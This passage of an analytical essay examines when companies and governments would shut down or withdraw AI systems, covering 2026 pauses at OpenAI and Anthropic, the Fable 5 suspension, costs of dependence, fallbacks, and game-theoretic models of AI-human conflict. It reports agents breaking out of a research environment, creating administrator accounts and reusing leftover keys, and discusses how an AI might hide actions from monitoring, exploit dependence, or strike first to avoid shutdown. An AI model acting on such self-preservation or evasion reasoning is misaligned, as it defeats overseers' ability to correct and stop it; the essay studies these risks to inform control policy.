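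OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environment. Some succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. But it judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood disclosed that a separate review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses that affected its commercial safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

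OpenAI's delay of Astra came closest to withholding a product. The company held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorized actions. The delay did not remove any model that customers were already using.

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. It stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones, then resumed both by August 31, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It kept some training environments closed until staff had reviewed them or better detection software was ready. In February, Anthropic had rolled back a pledge to pause training. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had also maintained it wouldn't need to pause if people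 followed its safety rules. It then paused, which suggests that a company's earlier statements are a poor guide to what it will do when alarmed.

### Whether customers lost a service

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and was already on sale. OpenAI's account lists the research model, related models and the security test among the things it shut down, but not the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have prevented the attack. This is plausible because OpenAI had removed some of those safeguards for the security test, but the company was judging its own product.

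Work on customer products continued during the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It is less clear whether customers kept their access during the September pause. OpenAI's statement that it was resuming "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, implies that they did. The reports on that pause don't describe an interruption for customers, but they don't rule one out.

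Neither CNA nor Diario TI lists a commercial model among the things Anthropic stopped. Anthropic did move about 150 product engineers to security work, which may have delayed new features, but customers can plan around a late feature more easily than around the loss of a service.

OpenAI did accept some interruptions for Astra's customers. Its monitoring software can pause a single task when the model appears to be doing something unauthorized. Users of the ChatGPT app may have to review the action before the task continues. If the task is running through the API, it stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Stopping one task at a time resembles the small, repeated penalties that Schelling recommended, and customers are more likely to tolerate it than a complete withdrawal.

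### Why a product is harder to stop than an experiment

A company that pauses training bears most of the loss itself, much of it later in the form of a delayed model, and staff can restart the run from a saved checkpoint. Withdrawing a product, by contrast, immediately deprives customers of something they use and may have a contract for. They can complain publicly or move to a competitor, and those who move may not return.

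Pausing research still has downsides. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems, and estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing used for the work it monitored. It also paused at a particularly awkward time for delays, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) and either could fall behind the other by releasing models later.

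A simple rule with invented numbers shows how the two costs affect a decision. Suppose a company will lose 100 if an AI is truly dangerous and it does nothing, and that stopping in time avoids the whole loss. It should stop when

(chance that the danger is real) × 100 > cost of stopping.

Suppose a company would lose 100 units by leaving a dangerous AI running, 3 by pausing a training run, and 40 by withdrawing a product. It should pause training once it thinks the chance that the AI is dangerous is above 3%, but withdraw the product only once that chance is above 40%. At 20%, it would stop training and keep selling. An AI in a widely used product could therefore arouse much more suspicion than an experimental one before anyone switched it off.

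The events of 2026 may show that companies stop AI systems when alarmed. OpenAI interrupted training twice in three months without a legal order, and Anthropic paused some of its own work. The events may also show that companies stop whatever they lose least by stopping. No customer is known to have lost a working model in these pauses, and OpenAI's longest holds were on a research model and a training run that no customer was using. The rule above is consistent with both readings, since the same company would pause research at 20% and refuse to withdraw a product.

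Cost may not be the only reason the companies chose to pause training. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Continuing the training could have made the behavior worse, so pausing it addressed a likely cause. Training was both the most relevant thing to stop and among the cheapest, so these cases can't show whether relevance or cost mattered more.

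### A rule that makes stopping the default

OpenAI's new monitoring rules may matter more for future incidents than the pauses themselves. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the activity probably crosses a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Unresolved disagreement among staff should therefore lead to a pause, much as a chip stops if its authorizers cannot agree to renew its license.

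OpenAI announced the rule for training and testing, and for all use of Astra with tools, but the published version does not commit the company to withdrawing a model from every customer after an alarm. The rule would probably have required a pause on June 27, when responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But staff still have to carry out the pause, and they could come under pressure to call an alarm false. The rule also depends on the monitoring system noticing the activity, and an agent could have used the weakness that METR and Redwood found to prevent that.

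### Why these pauses did not test a hardware exit

The agents had administrator access to some of the software that starts and stops programs in OpenAI's research systems. A determined AI might have used that access to interfere with a shutdown. OpenAI's account of its response mentions no such attempt, and its staff were able to end the agents' programs, close 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and lock away the research model. (Experiments on whether models resist shutdown are a separate line of evidence.)

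OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to persistence in solving their assigned tasks, and nothing in its account suggests that they were trying to protect their own computing power. An AI trying to do so might have used its administrator access to delay the staff or start copies elsewhere. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of how likely a switch is to work (p in the earlier model) against an AI that is trying to defeat it.

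Almost all the containment steps OpenAI described were in software, and none involved cutting power or disabling chips. Software was enough because the company could still control its machines. If the agents had locked the staff out, someone would have had to disconnect servers by hand, and there is no recorded example of a company doing that to a running AI in 2026.

Stopping the agents also did not undo what they had done. On July 19 a different research model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. An AI that expected a shutdown could deliberately leave keys and code for a successor. Whoever shut it down would then have to search every system it had touched, as well as withdraw its computing power.

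### What an AI could infer from the pauses

Suppose an AI is unsure whether it is dealing with a firm company, which would withdraw a profitable product after a serious breach, or a reluctant one, which would almost never do so. It initially thinks the two are equally likely. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a firm company would pause training with probability 0.95 and a reluctant one with probability 0.9. Seeing a pause therefore raises the AI's estimate that the company is firm only from 50% to

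0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9) = 51%.

If the company had instead withdrawn a product, the estimate would rise to 91%, assuming a firm company would do so with probability 0.5 and a reluctant one with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difference between the two actions. A reluctant company would also have paused research, so a pause does little to make a threat to withdraw a product credible.

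The AI could also compare how OpenAI treated the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI locked away the research model, which had no customers, but apparently kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which had many. There were good reasons for this, because GPT-5.6 Sol had done less and its commercial version had more safeguards. An AI might still conclude that having customers protects a model better than behaving well does, which would give it a reason to become widely used before breaking any agreement. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, which customers were already using, is more direct evidence of whether having customers would protect a model.

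## What withdrawal would cost people who depend on AI

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected cybersecurity partners could use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. By 9:59 p.m., according to the newsletter *Grounded*, programs that called either model got an error message directing them to Opus 4.8, an older model.

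Anthropic disagreed with the order but carried it out in less than five hours. A government can therefore withdraw a product quickly if the company that runs it cooperates.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department sent the order, a U.S. official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that those models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that result, though it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

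Officials disagreed. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), one said the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another source said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release.

On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, roughly 100 of them, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after an absence of about 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, which made the product slightly less useful to customers.

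Most customers spent those 18 days on other models. The Next Web reported that developers went back to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. A writer for ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, had to stop one project because the older Opus models were much less accurate at it. More than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the administration to lift the ban. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

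The harm was small because few people had come to rely on the model. The technology research firm Gartner made this point at the time in its note *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*. Even after Fable 5 returned, it brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than Opus 4.8, according to spending data that Gizmodo reported.

Officials ordered Fable 5 withdrawn even though it had customers, which is some evidence against the worry that they would never withdraw a popular AI. But the order was easy to give because the model was new and had good substitutes, and the officials did not lose a service they needed. They were worried about people misusing the model and had not accused it of breaking any agreement. Nobody withdrew any compute, since Anthropic's chips kept running other models. An AI could reasonably infer that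 officials will withdraw a three-day-old model, but not much about how they would treat one that hospitals had used for three years.

The suspension also gave little assurance to anyone trying to behave well. The order gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic could not tell what would trigger another order or how to avoid it.

A withdrawal can make the next one harder. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected the order to push customers toward open models, including those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own hardware, where no order to its developer can stop it. Gartner advised companies to avoid tying important work to one model or supplier. If companies do this by using several commercial services, any one of them can be withdrawn with less disruption,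 but if they run open models on their own machines, officials have many more places to search when they want to shut those models down.

### Why heavy use is not the same as dependence

User counts, which people often use to measure reliance on AI, don't show how much each user depends on it. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" when it objected to the order. Many of those users could go back to writing their own emails tomorrow, while a much smaller number of hospitals might be unable to schedule an operating room. The survey of chip verification described earlier found a similar gap between using AI and integrating it broadly into work.

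What matters for the exit option is how much people lose at first and how quickly they can replace it. Suppose a withdrawal costs v on the first day, and the daily loss halves every h days as people find substitutes. The total loss is then about

1.44 × v × h.

The next table compares the losses from a 15-hour outage, an 18-day suspension and a permanent withdrawal. The numbers are invented, and all three services are equally valuable at first.

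| Service | First day's loss (v) | Days to replace half (h) | Loss in 15 hours | Loss in 18 days | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine letters | 10 | 2 | 5.6 | 29 | 29 |
| Writing software | 10 | 10 | 6.1 | 103 | 144 |
| Hospital scheduling, after the schedulers have left | 10 | 200 | 6.2 | 175 | 2,885 |

After a 15-hour outage, the three services would look almost equally important. After 18 days the differences would be clear, but the hospital would still have suffered only 6% of its eventual loss. Short outages are therefore least informative about the services that would be hardest to give up.

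The harm also depends on whether people lose one AI or all of them. A company that can switch between four similar models may depend heavily on AI but very little on any one supplier. If one of four equal suppliers stopped, the other three would each need a third more capacity to serve everyone, which they might not have at short notice. An exit that disables chips could stop all four, and so could a breach by an AI if copies of it or closely related models run at several companies.

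### How dependence grows without anyone planning it

A company that adopts a useful AI has less reason to keep the staff and equipment it used before. After some years, nobody at the company knows the old procedure. Other companies build products on the AI, and their customers come to rely on those products. Each decision may be sensible, but together they make a shutdown more disruptive and give more people a reason to oppose one.

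In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues developed the broader version of this argument, called "gradual disempowerment". Governments, markets and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work. If AI does more of that work, people could gradually lose influence without any AI seizing power. Gruetzemacher counts this as an accidental loss of control. His examples include people who lose skills they need to survive and people who can no longer agree to switch the systems off.

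In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists dependence among 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates dependence and five others "difficult" to reverse. He considers another five almost impossible to reverse, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and the other four reversible. Barnett argues that the losses from restraint become more obvious as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life. Investors also commit money to data centers on the assumption that progress will continue, and people may grow attached to AI companions or welcome medical advances. In his analysis, dependence and the influence of AI companies reinforce each other.

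He also thinks job losses and misuse of AI could push in the other direction by turning the public against it. His ratings are judgments that are not based on measurements of dependence. No one can say at what point dependence would become too great, so he recommends that governments act early.

Barnett is mainly concerned with stopping the development of more dangerous systems. Under his preferred plan, people could keep using existing AI, so restraint would require less sacrifice and be more popular. That advantage is lost when the AI that has broken its agreement is the one people already use. Stopping it takes away a service they have today, as suggested by the fact that companies have paused training but been reluctant to withdraw products.

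An AI that wanted to keep its chips could benefit from people's dependence without threatening anyone. It could offer cheap, reliable help and wait until people had dismantled the alternatives. To overseers, this would look the same as good service from an honest AI, so they could not treat helpfulness as a warning sign. They could instead monitor whether hospitals, banks and utilities still had a working alternative.

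An AI that people are emotionally attached to would be harder to replace than a scheduling program. Someone who regards an AI as a friend might oppose its shutdown even if another model could do all the same tasks equally well. People who come to believe that an AI can suffer might also oppose shutting it down, for the AI's sake.

### What large outages reveal

Ordinary software failures give some idea of the losses when many organizations lose the same service at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud failures, estimated that the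 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

Airlines that lost the same software recovered at very different speeds. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over several days, partly because it struggled to restore the system that matches crews to planes, and estimated its loss at $500 million. Other large U.S. airlines recovered sooner. The difference came from how well each airline could work without its systems and restart them, so counting the computers that ran CrowdStrike's software would not have predicted it.

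The second case was a failure at Amazon's cloud computing centers in Northern Virginia on October 20, 2025. It disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites for about 15 hours. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. The total loss is very uncertain because that range is wide and insurance covers only part of what customers lose.

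Both outages were unlike a lasting withdrawal of AI because engineers were working to restore the service and customers knew they could postpone work until it returned. People can usually postpone a payment for 15 hours without harm, but not for a year. Daily losses could therefore rise during the first weeks of a real withdrawal, before people found substitutes, and the halving in the earlier formula would begin later.

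The CrowdStrike failure disabled whole computers, which a withdrawal of AI would not need to do. People who lost an AI service would still have their email, records and telephones, unless the AI ran those too. A planned withdrawal could also come with a warning, although that would give the AI time to respond.

Outages also don't show whether people would choose such losses. Nobody at CrowdStrike or Amazon had to decide that stopping the service was worth the damage. Officials chose the interruption in only one of the three cases, Fable 5, which also had the best substitutes.

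### Last resorts against an AI that has spread everywhere

The exit harms people most when the AI has copied itself to computers around the world. In the RAND study cited earlier, Vermeer considered three last resorts for that situation: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI to fight the rogue one.

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. It would also damage the power grid, hospitals and water systems that people there depend on. Barnett points out that some data centers are shielded against such pulses. An AI running in one of them might survive while an unshielded hospital nearby lost its equipment, so people could lose essential services without stopping the AI.

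Shutting down the internet would leave the machines intact, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI, although the AI would probably continue to spread. He expects severe shortages of food and medicine if networks fail for days, because supply chains now rely on them so heavily.

The third option would do the least direct damage. Vermeer described a "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete the rogue AI, and "digital vermin", simple programs that would multiply and use up the computing resources it needed. He was unsure whether the vermin could compete successfully. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the AI it pursued. People would then depend on a second powerful system that they might be unable to stop. Gruetzemacher would use such programs mainly to remove hidden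 copies after people had cut the rogue AI off from power or networks, because the programs could not quickly cut it off themselves.

Gruetzemacher proposes a rule that leaders should order a containment measure once the AI has done roughly as much damage as the measure itself would. He sorts the measures into classes, from those that affect at most one data center to a widespread shutdown of power and production, which could harm billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. The rule is reasonable for a single emergency, but if an AI knew the rule, it could do almost as much harm as the shutdown would and still expect to be left alone. Likewise, in the bargaining model from the first section, people tolerate more harm when a shutdown would be more disruptive.

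Gruetzemacher also suggests that officials may need standing instructions to shut down infrastructure if they lose contact with their leaders. This national dead-man's switch would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would be catastrophic. If a false alarm would kill 10 million people and had a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year even if no AI misbehaved. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the most extreme measures.

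His preferred remedy is to make society better able to survive a shutdown. Leaders would then be more likely to order one, and the threat of one would do more to deter an AI planning a takeover. He would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he finds that no country has acted on their work. Stocks of medicine and spare power equipment would also help. These preparations are useful in wars and natural disasters too, so they should be easier to fund than measures against AI alone.

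### Weaker models as a fallback

In less extreme cases, the most direct way to reduce the loss is to have a weaker, better understood model take over. Fable 5's customers moved to Opus 4.8 almost automatically, because it was already running and could accept the same kinds of request.

A fallback does more than soften the first few weeks. The earlier model assumed that people get nothing from AI after they leave. If a fallback preserves a share f of the benefit b for good, people compare the AI with that fallback, and the harm they will tolerate falls to

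(1 − f)b + (1 − D)c.

If people have lost skills they had before adopting the AI, f can even be negative. The following numbers are again invented, with b = 10 and D = 0.9.

| What people have left after the withdrawal | f | c | Harm tolerated per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than before they adopted the AI | −0.3 | 40 | 17 |
| What they had before | 0 | 40 | 14 |
| Practiced manual procedures | 0.2 | 15 | 9.5 |
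| A weaker model | 0.7 | 15 | 4.5 |
| A weaker model with a 50% chance of having to stop too | 0.35 on average | 15 | 8 |

Reducing the one-time disruption from 40 to 15 lowers the tolerated harm by only 2.5. A fallback that keeps 70% of the benefit lowers it by a further 7. So a good fallback strengthens the threat to withdraw more than a smooth transition does, as long as people can trust the fallback.

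The fallback in the last row is hard to trust because a weaker model from the same company may share the training methods and security flaws of the one it replaces. Someone who found a way to misuse the first model might be able to misuse the second, and the two might even cooperate. A fallback from another company, or a narrow program that can do only one job, would be safer but probably less convenient. The problem also gets worse the longer a fault goes unnoticed. If people discovered a fault that had been present in every model for five years, the last trustworthy model would be five years old.

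Gartner warned companies not to accept a supplier's automatic replacement model for every task. Some work should stop if the new model is less accurate or has different safety behavior. Gartner also said that some tasks can move to another model, but those that only the best model could do may have to "fail back" to people.

A weaker, safer fallback model also needs chips. If officials let the licenses on every chip in a data center lapse, the fallback stops along with the dangerous main AI. Operators would need to set aside some chips with separate licenses. If a service uses 10,000 chips and the fallback needs a quarter as many, the operator could reserve 2,500 chips and use them for less urgent work until an emergency. The main AI must not be able to reach the reserved chips, or it could keep running on them after officials shut down the rest.

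### Manual procedures and drills

Some services will have no trustworthy model to fall back on. A hospital could keep paper forms, staff who can schedule operations without AI, and an up-to-date copy of its records that the AI can't alter. Staff lose such skills when they don't use them, so they have to practice.

Few organizations seem ready even to stop an AI agent. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Kiteworks sells data security software and benefits from such findings. The survey also did not cover whether the organizations could keep working after a shutdown, which is usually harder.

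A drill would test both. An organization that worked without AI for one day in every 30 would give up about 3% of the benefit, or 0.33 per period if the benefit is 10. If the practice cut its disruption loss from 40 to 15, it would tolerate 2.5 less harm per period, several times the benefit lost to drills. This gain depends on the AI doing as much harm as people will tolerate.

One-day drills have the same weakness as short outages, because staff can leave difficult work until the next day. An occasional drill lasting several weeks would reveal more, but it would cost more and could endanger patients. Hospitals could limit that danger by testing one department at a time and letting staff turn the AI back on in an emergency. The number of times they did so would be a useful measure of dependence.

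If the AI sees a city run its hospitals and payment systems without it for a month during a drill, it has better reason to believe that people would withdraw its compute than if it only reads an emergency plan. But it might also learn where the city nearly failed, so organizers could publish the overall result and keep the weak points in records that the AI cannot read.

### Stopping some services before others

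Officials could withdraw an AI from the least critical uses first, such as advertising and entertainment, and keep it running in hospitals and power grids until they had replacements. Gartner recommended a similar ranking inside companies. Managers would list every process that used the suspended models and consider how critical each process was, how independently the AI ran it, how easily people could reverse the AI's actions and how much the process depended on a particular model.

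Withdrawing AI in stages spreads the disruption over time and lets the people who did the early work help with the rest. But the services left until last are the ones in which a hostile AI could do the most harm. If officials announced that they would never cut off hospitals, the AI would also have a reason to make itself indispensable there. It would be safer to plan replacements for hospitals first, even if officials intended to switch them over last. A slow withdrawal, like throttling, also gives the AI more time to respond.

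Keeping safe AI running while the dangerous AI stops would avoid much of this trouble. Barnett describes two ways to do this once a dangerous model exists. Inspectors could look for forbidden kinds of work on the chips, or check that the chips run only approved models. Both require oversight of even small clusters, because a model that needed 10,000 or more chips for training may run on just a few. He thinks this could be too difficult. If governments did not trust the monitoring, they might have to disconnect their chips altogether and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would deprive people of the safe systems too.

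Better monitoring would make withdrawal less disruptive for people who depend on AI, although engineers usually discuss monitoring as a way to detect violations. The more precisely officials can tell which chips a dangerous AI is using, the fewer other services they have to stop.

People would also have to know when it was safe to restore power and networks. Gruetzemacher warns that doing so before removing a hostile AI would bring back the original danger. The AI might have hidden copies of itself on ordinary devices, with a program to restart them when news reports described a return to normal. He recommends restarting data centers in a limited "safe mode" for checks. Searching for hidden copies could take months, so a shutdown that officials intended to be brief might last long enough to cause the losses in the last row of the earlier table on replacement times.

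### Who pays and who decides

Officials ordered the suspension of Fable 5, but Anthropic lost sales and customers abroad who could not vote for the administration lost the service. A source told Axios that the episode amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not want to defy the White House. Since officials in this position bear little of the loss, they can make credible threats, but they may also act on weak evidence.

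An authority that depends on the AI has a strong reason to put off a shutdown, as a health ministry would if its hospitals had to close. Giving the decision to an agency that doesn't use the AI would make the threat of shutdown more credible, much as Schelling's negotiator hands a threat to an agent who bears none of its losses. But hospitals and companies could still put pressure on the agency's political superiors. An appeal process or a requirement to publish evidence would protect them against careless orders but cause some delay.

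Another problem is that companies may not pay for fallbacks even when doing so would benefit them as a group. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same AI, and a proper fallback costs each of them $100,000 a year. Each fallback saves its owner $60,000 a year in losses from ordinary outages. It also makes a shutdown threat slightly more credible, which is worth $90,000 to the 1,000 companies together, or $90 to each. A company that bought a fallback would get back only $60,090 of its $100,000, although the group as a whole would gain $50,000. Each company would therefore wait for the others to buy fallbacks, and all 1,000 would remain unable to do without the AI.

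Governments already require hospitals to have backup generators. They could similarly require hospitals, banks and utilities to have tested fallbacks for AI, and let other companies decide for themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act also provides for backups, but it would make the AI company responsible for them. That company can keep an older model ready, but only the hospital can keep its staff practiced at working without AI.

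Small companies would probably need help. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that large companies can afford to use a wide range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same leading models. A levy on AI providers could pay for shared fallback services. It would make AI a little more expensive, and the providers people relied on most would pay the most.

If a public fund covered part of the losses that withdrawal caused hospitals and small firms, fewer of them might lobby against a shutdown order. But generous compensation would also remove their reason to prepare. The fund could avoid this by paying only organizations that had recently passed a drill in operating without AI.

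At present, customers would probably bear most of the loss. Gartner advised companies to check what their contracts promise about a model's availability, because most were not written with a government suspension in mind. The law firm Steptoe advised against relying on a single tool or model for anything critical. Following this advice would reduce the losses from a withdrawal, but companies have to do so while the AI is working well and backup arrangements seem wasteful.

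A reliable off switch might even increase dependence on AI. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that clear safety requirements could make organizations more willing to invest in AI. If they adopted more of it because they knew someone could switch it off, and kept no alternative, making the switch more reliable would also make it more disruptive to use.

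## Whether holding an off switch gives an AI reason to strike first

Dependence on an AI and weak off switches make people too slow to shut it down. But the power to shut an AI down can alarm one that has kept its bargain. An AI that expects to lose its chips anyway has reason to strike first, as in Schelling's discussion of surprise attack.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein model this danger as a game between humans and an AI. The AI is roughly as capable as humans and has goals that its owners only partly share. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack is anything that keeps the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown and retraining.

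| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the AI and the humans each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Humans have a reason to attack because the company that owns the AI loses whatever work the AI does toward its own goals. The company would rather replace an AI that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%. It gains from the replacement, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't deter it from striking first, because it already expects to be shut down.

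The result depends on the payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### A right to stay on or a right to trade

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving the AI a legal right not to be shut down would be a fragile remedy. To stop the AI from attacking, humans would have to leave it with a payoff of more than 1,000. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 themselves. Otherwise they would do better by ignoring the AI, which could then attack them unopposed. Both conditions can hold when an unopposed attack is worth 5,000, but not when it is worth 3,999. Humans would also give something up every year by respecting the right, so the AI would expect them to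 repeal it.

They propose instead that AIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court could enforce a deal of that size, but not a promise not to destroy the other side, because the court might not survive the breach. In their model each exchange gives each side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

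This calculation leaves out discounting. With discounting, even an endless series of exchanges may not be worth enough, though Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just require more exchanges. With a discount factor of D per exchange, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − D), which exceeds 5,000 only when D is above 0.9994. The total therefore depends heavily on how often the parties trade. At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, one exchange a day is worth about 10,400 in total, but one a week is worth only about 1,500.

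Even with frequent trade, either side would attack if it expected the other to. People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI better than humans at everything could still gain by hiring them for tasks that would distract it from more valuable work. This argument would fail if the AI ran short of something people need to live, such as energy.

### Bargains that fail when power shifts

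*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. But one side may expect the other to grow stronger and then break the agreement. Fearon attributed preventive war to this inability to make binding promises, rather than to a rival's growing power itself.

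*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found the same mechanism in preventive wars, attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In each case, a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war. To avoid war, the side that is weak now would have to promise the other a generous share later, but by then it would be strong enough to break that promise.

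An invented example shows how this could push humans toward an early shutdown. Humans and an AI share 10 per period, worth 100 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. A conflict would destroy a fifth of that total. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a conflict today, but only a 20% chance next period.

- If they fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64.
- If they wait, the AI need offer them only 0.2 × 80 = 16 next period, which is worth 14.4 today. Even if it also gave them all 10 this period, they would have only 24.4.

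Humans would therefore shut the AI down now, even though both sides would prefer a lasting split of 75 to 25. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to act first.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro disagree that such shifts lead to war by themselves. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* in Political Violence at a Glance, they argue that these wars require uncertainty, because rivals would deter a fully visible military build-up before it began. If they are right, a reliable count of the chips an AI controls would help keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein would likewise deny AIs broad rights to privacy, to improve themselves and to copy themselves.

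### How arbitrary shutdowns weaken the peace

Suppose an AI gains 10 per period from keeping its bargain with people and has a discount factor of 0.9. A successful strike is worth 150 to it and a failed one 0. If people would never shut it down unless it broke the bargain, keeping the bargain is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so striking has the higher expected value only if the chance of success is above 100/150, or 67%.

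Now suppose that in each later period people may shut the AI down for good with probability s, even though it has done nothing wrong. Peace is then worth

10 / [1 − 0.9(1 − s)].

| Risk of arbitrary shutdown per period | Value of peace to the AI | A strike pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67% |
| 2% | 85 | 56% |
| 5% | 69 | 46% |
| 10% | 53 | 35% |
| 25% | 31 | 21% |

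An AI whose strike had an even chance of success would keep the peace if the risk of being shut down were 2% per period, but would strike if it were 5%. More trade could compensate the AI for this risk, but at 10% it would need to gain 19 per period from trade, instead of 10, to value peace as highly as it would with no risk.

In this model, unpredictable use of a switch weakens the peace. But removing the switch would not necessarily make people safer, because it would also change the chance that a strike succeeds.

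### Why people might keep the switch

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein by proposing that an AI should legally own its weights and the compute it needs, with a claim as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. People would extend these rights gradually as both sides showed they could be trusted. If one AI tried to seize power, humans and the other AIs would share an interest in stopping it.

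But people who had given up the compute could enforce later bargains only with the help of those other AIs. A switch that people use only after a breach gives an AI a reason to keep its agreements, and without a switch, people might have nothing to withhold. Handing over the chips is also the kind of concession Powell warned about, because it weakens the human side in every later negotiation.

Salib and Goldstein would let people keep the switch. They write that even an imperfect one would keep conflict damaging for an AI. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI much more than it hurt people. The AI's rights would come with duties, such as not improving itself without human oversight. Once it owned property, courts could fine it for small violations, so people would not have to answer every breach with a shutdown.

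### An AI that prefers a working switch

An AI might leave the switch alone because it thinks people know better than it does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that wants what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Proposing the plan first is worth 6 on average, because a human who knows what they want will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot therefore prefers to keep the switch working.

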